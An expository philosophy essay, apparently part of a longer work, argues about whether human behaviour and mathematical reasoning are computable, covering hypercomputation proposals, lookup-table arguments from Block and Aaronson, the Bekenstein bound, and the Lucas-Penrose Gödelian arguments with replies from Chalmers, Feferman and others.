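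Someone who believes that a non-physical mind moves the body will reject the claim that behaviour results from physical processes. Their view implies that some brain cells fire when their chemical and electrical surroundings alone would not make them fire, which nobody has observed. Even if this happened, a machine might be able to copy the mind's role, as Chalmers said of consciousness.

The claim that a computer can simulate every physical process is harder to assess. Piccinini distinguishes a modest thesis, which covers only what computing mechanisms compute, from a bold one, which covers all physical systems. The modest thesis is plausible, but applying it to the brain requires first showing that the brain is a computing mechanism. The bold thesis covers brains, but Piccinini argues that any truly random process would make it false and that it is hard to state precisely for quantities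 that vary continuously. Separately, he adds that computers can approximate a chaotic system's behaviour only for a relatively short time.

A computer cannot reproduce the particular history of a random process. But if the laws governing the process are computable, it could calculate the probability of each possible history, as it could for a machine that tosses coins. A simulation with its own source of randomness would behave in the same range of ways. For example, a chess player who tosses coins to make her moves unpredictable would win just as often, on average, with a different set of tosses.

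Continuity matters only if behaviour depends on infinitely many digits of some quantity. The thermal motion of molecules constantly disturbs brain cells, so it is hard to see how the hundredth digit of a voltage could usefully affect a person's plans.

Chaos is a more practical problem. In a chaotic system, a tiny initial error grows until the simulation no longer matches the original. This is why weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks. But a weather simulation that is wrong about next month's storms can still produce the right kinds of storms about as often as they really occur. Likewise, after a few seconds an emulation might say something different from the original person but act just as sensibly. A slammed door might also have changed what the person said without making them act less sensibly.

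Piccinini also argues that even if the bold thesis were true, it would not explain what is special about minds, because it applies equally to stomachs. People who say that the mind is a computer usually want such an explanation. This is a good objection to using physics to support a theory of how the mind works, but the computability premise does not include such a theory. A computer that could simulate a shrewd merchant only in the way it simulates digestion could still choose when to buy tea.

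It remains uncertain whether all the relevant laws of nature are computable. All the signs are that the equations physicists use for atoms, molecules and electric currents are computable. But Penrose thinks that brains exploit an incomputable process in quantum gravity, for which physicists have no agreed theory. The philosophers Landgrebe and Smith reject Deutsch's principle because, they argue, complex systems have no adequate mathematical models. However, the argument does not depend on the full physical thesis. If a computer could simulate everything except the inside of a black hole, the thesis would be false, but brains would still be computable.

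### Waves, exact weights and black holes

Logic alone does not rule out a hypercomputer. A Turing machine that took a minute over its first step, and half as long over each later step as over the one before, would complete infinitely many steps within two minutes. To determine whether a program stops, the machine would write "runs for ever" in one square, simulate the program, and change the entry to "stops" if the program stopped. After two minutes the square would contain the right answer.

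No such machine could exist under the known laws of physics. The hundredth step would be too short for light to cross a proton. Potgieter (2004), in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation*, reviews these accelerating machines and suggests toning down claims to have broken the Turing barrier. More interesting proposals start from accepted physical theories.

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published one of the best known in 1981. They showed that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can turn a computable initial wave into an incomputable one. Here is an example along the lines of theirs. Suppose that the initial disturbance *f* depends only on the distance *r* from a central point, that it starts at rest, and that waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time. The wave equation then gives the height of the wave at the centre at time *t* as

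*f*(*t*) + *t f*′(*t*),

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. At time 1 the height is *f*(1) + *f*′(1), so the wave converts a slope at distance 1 into a height at the centre.

It remains to find an initial wave that is computable but has an incomputable slope. Run all computer programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and let *a*(*n*) be the number of the *n*th program that stops. Near distance 1, build *f* by adding up ripples, where the *n*th ripple is

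2⁻ⁿ · 2⁻ᵃ⁽ⁿ⁾ · sin(2ⁿ(*r* − 1)).

The ripples become so low that a computer can calculate *f* to any accuracy by adding enough of the early ones. But each ripple is also twice as tightly packed as the one before, so the factor 2⁻ⁿ that makes the ripples low cancels out in the slope. The slope at distance 1 is therefore the sum of 2⁻ᵃ⁽ⁿ⁾ over all *n*. The *k*th binary digit of this sum is 1 if program *k* stops and 0 if it doesn't. No program can calculate the slope, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

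Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong replied in 2002 with a proof that the later wave is computable if the description of the initial wave also gives its slope to any desired accuracy. The later wave is also computable if the measure of how close two waves are takes their slopes into account. In the example, the wave equation turns an incomputable slope already present in the initial wave into an incomputable height later. Weihrauch and Zhong concluded that the result probably does not help to build a wave computer that beats a Turing machine.

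The example also requires infinitely fine ripples. If the unit of distance is a metre, the fortieth ripple's wavelength is less than a tenth of the width of an atom, and neither air nor water has ripples that short. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as an open question whether initial conditions like Pour-El and Richards's are physically possible. Nobody has suggested how a brain could set them up.

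Analogue neural networks look closer to biology. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks of simple artificial neurons whose connection strengths, or weights, can be any real numbers, including those with infinitely many digits. One weight could be a decimal whose *n*th digit is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 otherwise. The network can read the digits one at a time by repeatedly multiplying this weight by ten and removing the whole-number part. It can therefore determine whether any given program halts, which no Turing machine can do for all programs.

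The network needs an exact weight, because an error of one part in a million would spoil roughly everything after the sixth digit. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that the usual kinds of noise, even in arbitrarily small amounts, limit such networks to what a machine with a fixed, finite memory can do. Real brain cells are far noisier than that. The logician Martin Davis objected that these networks produce incomputable results only because someone has put an incomputable number in. A weight set by chance would almost certainly be incomputable too, but its digits would be useless for answering questions about programs.

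General relativity offers a different method, because some of the spacetimes that Einstein's equations allow would let a computer run for an infinite time while a traveller who receives its signals waits only a finite time. For example, a traveller could fall into a suitable rotating black hole while a computer outside simulated a program and sent a signal if the program stopped. If no signal had arrived by a certain moment, the traveller would know that the program never stops. István Németi and his colleagues argue that such a device is compatible with accepted scientific principles and that people might someday build one. It would be a deterministic machine that works in steps, in the everyday sense, but it falls outside Gandy's assumptions.

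The proposal would be extremely hard to carry out, because the computer needs unlimited memory and energy and must never break down, and the traveller has to survive signals that gravity compresses to higher and higher energies. It is still a serious reason to doubt that the physical thesis holds without exception. But it doesn't cast doubt on whether brains are computable because, as Piccinini points out, there is little reason to believe that brain cells have access to such exotic spacetimes.

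### Davis's objection

Davis doubted that anyone could recognise a hypercomputer even if they owned one. Suppose a company sells a sealed box that is supposed to solve the halting problem, and a customer tests it on a million programs. An ordinary computer with a stored list of the box's answers would have given the same ones. This is true for any finite number of tests, so no finite output can show that a device is a hypercomputer.

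The customer would also have trouble checking the box's answers. She can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but to confirm that it runs for ever she needs a proof. An ordinary computer can search through all the proofs from a given set of axioms, so it would eventually find that proof without the box. The hypercomputer would therefore be most useful for the answers she couldn't check.

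A defender of hypercomputers can reply that scientists accept many general laws on the basis of finitely many observations. If a well-tested physical theory implied that the box solved the halting problem, and the box passed every feasible test, it would be reasonable to believe the theory. This seems right, but the evidence would then come mainly from knowing how the box works, and nobody has such evidence for any device. *Turing's Titanic Machine?* quotes Davis's opinion that the success of modern computers makes any more general form of computation "extremely doubtful", but their success at computing computable things is only weak evidence that no more general form exists.

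Davis's point implies that no finite list of human achievements, however impressive, can show whether the brain is computable or a hypercomputer. Some program could produce the same list, and so could a hypercomputer.

### Faizal and colleagues on physics and undecidability

Most hypercomputation proposals describe a particular device. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that no algorithm could capture all of physics. They represent a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with a list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. They require it to be consistent and able to express basic arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem then implies that some true statements in the system's language do not follow from its axioms.

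Faizal and colleagues hold that these unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the detailed state of a particular black hole. They add an "external truth predicate", which certifies truths that no algorithm can derive, and propose that it operates in nature. Since any simulation would be algorithmic, they conclude that the universe cannot be a simulation. If they were right, the physical Church-Turing thesis would be false.

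Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they have confused what one can prove about a process with what the process can do. The reply is a short comment written as a personal project, but its main example is easy to check. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is either alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. People have built patterns that work as universal computers, so no program can correctly predict for every pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet a child can work out the next generation of any finite pattern by counting neighbours, without answering that undecidable question.

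The same distinction applies to the physical examples that Faizal and colleagues cite. One is a theorem by Toby Cubitt and his colleagues about the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest energy level and the next one up. They designed model materials in which the gap depends on whether a given program ever stops, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether there is a gap. But the theorem is about idealised materials of unlimited size, and Cubitt admits that the models are somewhat artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a Turing machine might be able to simulate a system even if it cannot answer every question about it.

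The argument has other problems. Faizal and colleagues define the truths that the theory misses as truths about whole numbers, but they do not derive the black hole example from Gödel's theorem. They also misstate a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given statement or number. They claim that a theory can't decide any statement whose complexity exceeds a certain bound. But even simple arithmetic proves that *n* = *n* for every whole number *n*, however complex. Chaitin showed that the theory cannot prove of any particular number that its complexity exceeds a certain bound.

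*Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) adds that if a statement is unprovable in one theory, one can always construct another theory that proves it. Gödel's result therefore does not prevent physicists from finding axioms for a particular physical theory. The new theory will have unprovable statements of its own, but these would matter to physicists only if they affected something observable.

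To refute the physical thesis, Faizal and colleagues would need a process whose next state depends on the answer to an undecidable question, like the imaginary particle that moves left if program *n* stops. Redden asks for evidence of such a process, but then claims that no hypercomputer has been shown to be possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis". This repeats the old mistake of applying a thesis about human calculators to physics. Faizal and colleagues' closest candidate is the collapse of quantum states under gravity, an idea they share with Penrose. They argue that collapse is not algorithmic because quantum logic is undecidable, but that undecidability is again a fact about what people can prove.

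## Why any finite stretch of behaviour is computable

Davis's customer could match the sealed box's outputs with a stored list because she had tested it only finitely many times. A list can also cover cases that never come up. Suppose an agent has a limited lifespan, can distinguish only finitely many inputs, and has finitely many actions. A finite table can then record what the agent would do after every history it could have. A Turing machine with this table built into its rules would behave identically, so the agent's behaviour is computable, whatever goes on inside it.

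### A table for every history

Consider an agent that receives one bit, 0 or 1, and responds with one bit, and does this 100 times before it wears out. Suppose for now that it never acts at random. By its first response it has received either 0 or 1, so the table needs two entries. By its second response it has received 00, 01, 10 or 11, which adds four more, and the number doubles at every step. The total is

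2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 2,

or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries. The table can leave out the agent's own earlier responses, because the earlier inputs determine them.

At one bit per entry, the table would fill about 300,000 trillion one-terabyte drives, but using it would take little computation. If the entries form a branching tree, the machine only has to follow one branch for each bit it receives. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) notes more generally that, with enough memory, a lookup table can reduce the computing to a minimum.

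Many agents need much less memory than the table takes up. An agent that always repeats the last bit it received has a table of the same size, but a one-line program can replace it. Most tables, however, can't be replaced by a much shorter program, because there are far more tables than short programs. The table therefore shows that a program exists, but not how large the smallest one is.

The argument works even for a hypercomputer. Suppose an agent contains a halting oracle, and people ask it whether programs of at most 100 bits halt. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 2 such programs, so a Turing machine could match the oracle on all of them with a lookup table the same size as before. The halting problem is undecidable only because it covers infinitely many programs. But no program could produce the correct table for every length, since it would then solve the halting problem.

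Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies the argument to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He generously allows 10²⁰ bits for everything two people would exchange before one was satisfied that the other was conscious. A table with a reply for every possible conversation up to that length would be finite, though too large to fit in the observable universe. Aaronson concludes that computability theory is the wrong place to look for any fundamental obstacle to passing the test. The same 10²⁰ bits would also cover an 80-year life at about 40 billion bits a second.

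### Continuous inputs and noise

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that a person's possible inputs can be treated as finite in number, even though light and sound vary continuously. He imagines a covering over the sense organs that rounds every stimulus, so that 0.111… becomes 0.11. If the rounding is fine enough, he thinks, it will not affect the brain or behaviour, because no physical system can amplify differences without limit. He also imagines Martians who are like people except that their eyes send their brains grids of black and white dots. Nobody would take this difference as a reason to deny that the Martians were intelligent.

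Rounding can matter near a threshold. A thermostat that comes on below 19 degrees should respond differently to 18.999 and 19.001, which both round to 19.0. But real sensors are noisy, so very close to 19 degrees the thermostat will sometimes come on and sometimes not. Its chance of coming on changes gradually with the temperature, so a table with closely spaced temperatures can record that chance to any desired accuracy.

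Noise also limits how much a system can remember. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) describes a proposed law that even a noisy system that runs forever can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could solve with comparable memory. Researchers have proved this for several kinds of system and noise. Siegelmann's *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* extends the limit that Maass and Orponen proved for noisy neural networks to a broad class of other noisy machines.

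### The Bekenstein bound

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general limit in 1981, based on a thought experiment about dropping an object into a black hole. The object takes its entropy with it, which is the logarithm of the number of microscopic states it could be in. In exchange, the black hole gains entropy that depends on the object's energy and size. If the object had too much entropy, the total would fall, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. Bekenstein (2005), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, gives the limit as

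*S* ≤ 2π*ER*/ħ*c*,

where *S* is the entropy, *E* is the object's total energy including its mass, *R* is the radius of a sphere that encloses it, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts the result into bits. For a brain with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimetres, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

According to Bekenstein, physicists no longer dispute the formula for complete, isolated objects with weak gravity in ordinary spacetime. Blood, heat and nerve signals constantly enter and leave a living brain, so it isn't isolated and the figure is only a rough guide.

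A limit on entropy may not limit every kind of information. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, call the claim that it does "folklore rather than established fact". They consider a stationary sender and an accelerating receiver who has access to only part of space. The number of ordinary bits or qubits the receiver can obtain obeys the bound. But the receiver can obtain more than the bound allows of "zero-bits", a weaker quantum resource useful for testing whether a message matches a particular candidate. The exception disappears if similar restrictions apply to the sender.

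Words and movements carry ordinary information, so the exception probably does not affect the table. The argument does not depend heavily on the bound, because noise limits what people can distinguish to far less than 10⁴² bits. The bound is mainly useful against someone who suspects that the brain avoids noise. It limits what the brain can store but does not show that the brain's processes are computable. If the agent's life is bounded, however, the table covers even uncomputable processes, as it did for the halting oracle.

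### Randomness, timing and the environment

If an agent acts partly at random, its table has to contain probabilities. The table also has to list the agent's earlier responses, since the inputs no longer determine them. For the 100-step agent, this increases the number of entries to about 10⁶⁰. A probability might be an uncomputable number, but the table can hold a rounded value. If every probability is correct to within one in a billion, the chance of any outcome over the 100 steps is correct to within one in ten million.

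The agent could achieve its goals at least as well without randomness. It could toss all its coins in advance, one set for each possible history, write down the results, and follow that fixed table. In any given mix of environments, the agent's average success is the average success of the tables it might have written, so at least one of those tables does at least as well as the agent.

How long a person takes to respond also depends on the question. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines a judge who asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203. A person would probably need longer for the division, so the judge would recognise a machine that took the same time over both. McDermott therefore adds a time in milliseconds to every character in the table. An hour contains only 3.6 million milliseconds, so the table is still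 finite.

The environment might be uncomputable even if the agent is computable. Suppose an agent watches the imaginary particle that moves left if program *n* stops and right if it runs for ever, and raises the matching hand each time. If this went on for ever, no program without input could produce the same sequence of raised hands. But a Turing machine connected to a camera could, by copying the particle's moves. The agent's π is therefore computable and very simple.

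For the same reason, the table can handle news. Block considers the objection that a machine with replies recorded last year could not discuss this year's events. He answers that it could imitate someone who had been on a desert island, or that its programmers could update it. A table of the agent's full π would not need updating, because news reaches the agent as input and the table already has an entry for every news report the agent could receive.

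### Block's unintelligent machine

Block introduced his table to show that behaviour alone does not make something intelligent. In his version, a very large team of programmers lists every sensible conversation that can be typed in an hour. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins like the current one and types its next sentence. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. He argues only that the machine is logically possible.

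Block thinks this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which produces brilliant games but is no evidence that the man is brilliant.

McDermott replies that the table need not come from people who thought of the remarks. If scientists had a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table with the same replies, the way programmers optimise software. He argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the original model should attribute them to the table too. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

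Block's point matters for psychology, because psychologists want to know how people produce their behaviour, and a list of everything Aunt Bertha would say does not explain how she thinks of it. The point matters much less for what machines could do, because a machine using the table could still buy tea as cheaply as the man in Searle's room. Block agrees, and argues that a robot with a suitable table could have every behavioural capacity that people have.

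### Why uncomputability requires an unbounded agent

For people with ordinary lifespans, the computability premise is therefore true under fairly modest assumptions. This is a weak result, because it would hold even if people had halting oracles in their heads. Anyone who claims that human behaviour is uncomputable must mean the behaviour of an idealised person with an unlimited lifespan.

Block considers the objection that a proper test of intelligence would have no fixed length. He replies that few people could pass a ninety-year test, and nobody could pass a five-hundred-year one. The objector then appeals to linguists such as Noam Chomsky, who hold that people can understand sentences of any length if we ignore distraction, limited memory and death. Block agrees that people probably have an unlimited capacity in this idealised sense, and that his machine does not.

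Such idealisations are often reasonable. An eight-digit calculator can give only finitely many answers, but "it multiplies" describes it better than a list of those answers would. But an unlimited ability can still be computable, as multiplication is. Even if an immortal mathematician could eventually do something no Turing machine can, a table could still record everything a real mathematician would do in a fifty-year career. The idealisation would then matter in practice only if it explained why programs that match the real mathematician have to be enormous or very hard to find.

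### Aaronson's case for complexity

Aaronson argues that sceptics about AI should make a claim about the computing resources a program would need. Penrose recognised that a computer might produce the right mathematical statements, but replied that it could do so "purely by chance", without understanding and against absurd odds. Aaronson objects that this reply gives up on finding a task that people can perform and computers cannot, and turns to what happens inside the machine. Computability theory cannot address that, because it concerns only whether a suitable program exists.

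Aaronson suggests that Penrose could instead have claimed that any program that passes the Turing test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test, so that a lookup table is close to the best possible method. Each additional bit of input doubles the size of the table. Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any observable process, and a table would reach it with just over 400 bits of input, or about 50 typed characters. If this claim were true, no computer in the observable universe could simulate a person through an ordinary conversation.

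Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim. Even if it is true, he sees little hope of proving it with current mathematics. Mathematicians have not even proved the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find. Sudoku puzzles of unlimited size would be an example, because they are NP-complete, which means that a quick method for solving them would give a quick method for every problem whose answers are quick to check.

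If people could solve all NP-complete problems quickly, that would be excellent evidence for the exponential claim, but they could then also factor enormous numbers, which they are clearly bad at. Aaronson thinks it more plausible that people have an advantage in special cases with an overall pattern. For example, anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons will not fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon in each. Many standard algorithms take exponentially long to solve the same problem when it is written as a logical formula, because they keep trying different arrangements. But a sceptic would have to show that no efficient program could detect such patterns, and a program could detect this one by counting the pigeons.

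Another of Block's imaginary machines gives a reason to doubt the exponential claim. It simulates a person by calculating how the states of all their neurons change. To simulate a conversation twice as long, the machine solves the same equations for twice as many steps, so the amount of computation need not grow exponentially. Someone who accepts the exponential claim must therefore deny that a computer can simulate neurons accurately enough with a reasonable amount of computation for each second of conversation.

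A program might also be short and fast but still be hard to find. The mathematician Gil Kalai pointed out to Aaronson that an efficient program for passing the Turing test might exist even if finding it took exponential resources. An ordinary computer could then simulate a human brain efficiently, but people might never be able to write the program.

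## Gödel's theorem and the claim that human reasoning is not computable

The best-known argument that mathematicians with unlimited time could do more than any computer starts from two theorems the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas proposed it in 1961, and Roger Penrose defended his own versions in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

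### The incompleteness theorems

The theorems of a formal system are the statements that follow from its axioms by its rules. One axiom of Peano arithmetic, a formal system for whole numbers, is that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. A program can check whether each step of a proof follows the rules. It can also list all the theorems, one after another, by going through every string of symbols and picking out the proofs. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement.

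In his first incompleteness theorem, Gödel proved that no consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also describe what the system proves. For any such system F, he constructed a sentence, G(F), that is true exactly when F does not prove it.

Gödel's theorem is easier to follow with programs. Let F be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to check computations, and let Searcher be a program that goes through the proofs in F one at a time and stops if it finds a proof that Searcher never stops. (A program can refer to itself because it can contain instructions for writing out its own text.) Suppose F proves that Searcher never stops. Searcher then finds the proof and stops. But F can check any computation that stops, so F also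 proves that Searcher stops, which contradicts the assumption that F is consistent. F therefore cannot prove that Searcher never stops, even though this is true, because Searcher keeps looking for a proof that does not exist.

The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F includes slightly more arithmetic, the reasoning in the last paragraph can be carried out within F, so F proves "If F is consistent, then Searcher never stops." If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove that Searcher never stops, which a consistent F cannot do.

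F can therefore prove the conditional statement as well as any person can. To conclude outright that Searcher never stops, a person also needs a reason to think that F is consistent. Mathematicians have good reasons to think so when F is Peano arithmetic. Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, although his proof uses a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

### Lucas's argument

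The argument in Lucas (1961), *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has five steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of initial assumptions, so the truths of arithmetic that it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is a good model of a mind, this system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic.
3. The system therefore has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
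4. A person can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the machine cannot do everything that the person's mind can do.

Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine and Lucas replies with its Gödel sentence. If the opponent adds that sentence as a new axiom, the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. If the opponent adds a rule that generates an infinite series of Gödel sentences, the new machine still has a Gödel sentence of its own. Letting the machine make random choices does not help either, because it must choose only among valid steps, and no series of those steps proves the Gödel sentence.

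The opponent can continue the series a long way, though. The series can start with Peano arithmetic, with each later system adding the statement that the previous one is consistent. After infinitely many steps, the opponent can combine all these systems into one, add the statement that it is consistent, and continue. The logician Feferman, in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, credits Turing with proving in 1939 that such series eventually yield every true statement that a given program never stops. But no mechanical procedure can specify in advance all the ways of continuing.

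The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas had given no reason to believe he could recognise all the correct continuations. Lucas answered that he needs only one true sentence the machine cannot produce. He is right, but he needs such a sentence for whichever machine his opponent names, including one that continues the series further than he can follow.

### Consistency and mistakes

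The weakest step is the claim that a person can see that the Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's first theorem implies only that the sentence is true if the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this too. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that it is consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* reports that the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem with Lucas before Lucas's 1961 paper.

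Suppose someone gives a mathematician ten million pages of code and explains that it produces exactly the theorems she could ever prove. She may not know whether the code will ever produce a contradiction. Paul Benacerraf similarly argued in 1967 that people might be machines whose specification is too complex for them to understand, in which case they could not use Gödel's theorem to show that they are not those machines. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help. They could help write down the Gödel sentence, since a program can construct it from the code, but somebody would still have to find out whether the code is consistent.

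Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas accepts that people contradict themselves, but compares this to a machine's occasional malfunctions. He argues that an inconsistent system can prove any statement, whereas people are selective about what they assert and give up one half of a contradiction when they notice it. He adds that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all, but this assumption may be false even if they need it.

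An inconsistency can also stay hidden for a long time. Mathematicians once assumed that for every condition there is a set of all the things that meet it. This leads to a contradiction if the condition is "is not a member of itself", because the resulting set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. People who made the assumption did not also assert that 0 = 1. Lucas mentions this example and admits that he cannot completely rule out a similar surprise in arithmetic. He answers that mathematicians would then revise their axioms. They would, but their readiness to do so does not show that they know their current axioms are consistent.

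A machine can have the same readiness. A very simple program can write "program *n* never stops" for each *n* in turn, while running all the programs side by side, and cross out an entry when its program stops. It makes infinitely many mistakes but corrects each of them, and the entries it never crosses out are exactly the true ones. They include a Gödel sentence, in the form "Searcher never stops", for every consistent system with enough arithmetic. However, someone reading the list can never tell, from the list alone, which of the remaining entries will survive.

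Lucas is right that Gödel's results still limit a self-correcting machine. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) extends the theorems to such machines, counting a statement as accepted if the machine eventually asserts it and never retracts it. But even if mathematicians were bound to arrive, after enough corrections, at every truth about which programs never stop, it would not follow that they exceed computers, because the program does the same. Lucas's argument requires mathematicians to reach such truths with certainty.

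C. H. Whiteley objected in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would be inconsistent if he asserted it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so. The example shows that humans, like machines, can be unable to consistently assert some truth about themselves, though it does not prove that Lucas is a machine.

### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose's first argument in *Shadows of the Mind* has a more cautious conclusion, that mathematicians do not establish mathematical truth by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this conclusion but sees no threat to AI in it, because people's reasoning might follow a sound system without their being able to tell that it is sound.

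Penrose tries to exclude this possibility by arguing that people could inspect F. He says they would see that its axioms were true, and he finds it hard to believe that they had relied all along on rules of inference they found dubious. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules that yield the same theorems, but a single rule might then be as complicated as the brain, and people could use it reliably without being able to verify it.

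Chalmers does not object to the idea that they could discover that they are F by examining their own brains, but they would then be using information from their senses as well as the resources of F. A machine could likewise learn from an outside source that it is sound, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true. Gödel's theorem only rules out the machine proving this unaided.

The second argument, which Chalmers considers much better, begins by supposing that one is a given formal system. In simplified form:

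1. Suppose that F captures every method of proof open to me, or "I am F" for short.
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound. If I add the statement "I am F" to F, the resulting system, F′, is sound too.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence.
5. But I have just derived it from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is meant to include everything I can derive from that supposition.
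6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Nobody has to look through ten million pages of code in this version, because the soundness of F follows from the soundness of the person. The argument therefore avoids Benacerraf's objection. Chalmers supposes that the person knows they are F, so the conclusion is only that nobody could ever discover which formal system they are. Penrose (1996), replying to Chalmers, says that supposing "I am F" is enough. The conclusion is then stronger, because anyone who can consider a system F can show that they are not F, even without evidence that they are.

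The argument depends on human mathematics being sound, but mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error 11 years later. Drew McDermott used this example against Penrose. Penrose answers that such mistakes are correctable, and that he is concerned only with what mathematicians regard as "unassailably true". McDermott found this notion too vague. It is also unclear how to identify unassailable results in advance, since many competent mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof.

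### Knowing that one is sound

Chalmers has a deeper objection, based on an idea of Daryl McCullough's. He argues that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a machine. Imagine a person who draws simple logical conclusions from her beliefs and is always aware of what she believes. She knows both of these things about herself, and she is certain that her beliefs are consistent. Using Gödel's method, she constructs a sentence G that means "I do not believe G". She can then reason as follows:

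- If I believed G, I would be aware of it, so I would also believe "I believe G".
- But I know what G means, so I would believe "I do not believe G" as well, and my beliefs would be inconsistent.
- My beliefs are consistent, so I do not believe G.
- This is what G means, so G is true.

She has now proved G, so she believes it. By the first two steps, her beliefs are inconsistent.

No step in deriving the contradiction assumes that the reasoner is a computer. An immaterial soul, or a being with a halting oracle, would reach the same contradiction if it met the same conditions. Because a contradiction arises even without the assumption "I am F", the one in Penrose's argument doesn't show that this assumption is false. Chalmers thinks we should instead give up the assumption that people know they are sound. They may be sound without being able to know it beyond all doubt.

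Penrose replies that certainty about one's own soundness leads to no contradiction if it covers only statements of the form "this computation never stops". He imagines an oracle that asserts exactly the true statements of this form. It can trust all its assertions because "I do not believe G" does not have this form. But if F is a formal system, its Gödel sentence does have this form, as does "Searcher never stops", so Penrose thinks his own argument still works.

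He is right that this kind of trust is consistent, but it leaves a gap in his second step, which assumes that a sound system stays sound when a true statement is added. That holds if all the system's theorems are true, but it can fail if we know only that its theorems about computations that never stop are true. One example, which Feferman uses against a different claim of Penrose's, starts with Peano arithmetic and adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

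By the second incompleteness theorem, adding the false statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent system, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The new system is also right whenever it proves that a computation never stops, because if the computation did stop, the system could also prove that it stops and would be inconsistent. Yet adding the true statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" makes the new system inconsistent. In the same way, adding "I am F" to F could produce falsehoods even if F had met Penrose's restricted standard. To rule this out, Penrose seems to need soundness in the wider sense, which brings back Chalmers's contradiction.

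### Feferman's criticism

Feferman criticises Penrose's argument but shares his conclusion. He finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but writes that the Gödelian argument does nothing to strengthen his opinion. He lists several technical errors in Penrose's book, most of which involve confusing consistency with a stronger property called ω-consistency. He does not think these errors alone undermine Penrose's case, and Penrose accepted the corrections.

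Feferman's more important criticism concerns how people come to accept a Gödel sentence. Penrose thinks they understand what the system is about, for example an infinite universe of sets, and see that its axioms are true there. Feferman points out that few philosophers of mathematics hold this view of sets, and that accepting a Gödel sentence doesn't require it. Logicians can often show that a strong system is consistent if a weaker and less controversial one is. A person who trusts the weaker system can then accept the stronger system's Gödel sentence without any insight into infinite sets. Each of these proofs is ordinary mathematics that a computer could check.

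Feferman's own reason for doubting computational models is that mathematicians find proofs using hunches, analogies and experience, rather than by listing theorems until the right one turns up. Nobody has general rules for this, and he concludes that machines cannot share the understanding involved. But a program does not have to find proofs by exhaustive search, and AI systems that have recently proved new theorems do not rely on it alone. That people cannot state the rules they follow does not show that no program could produce the same results.

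### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some problems about the whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that the human mind could never solve them by any method.

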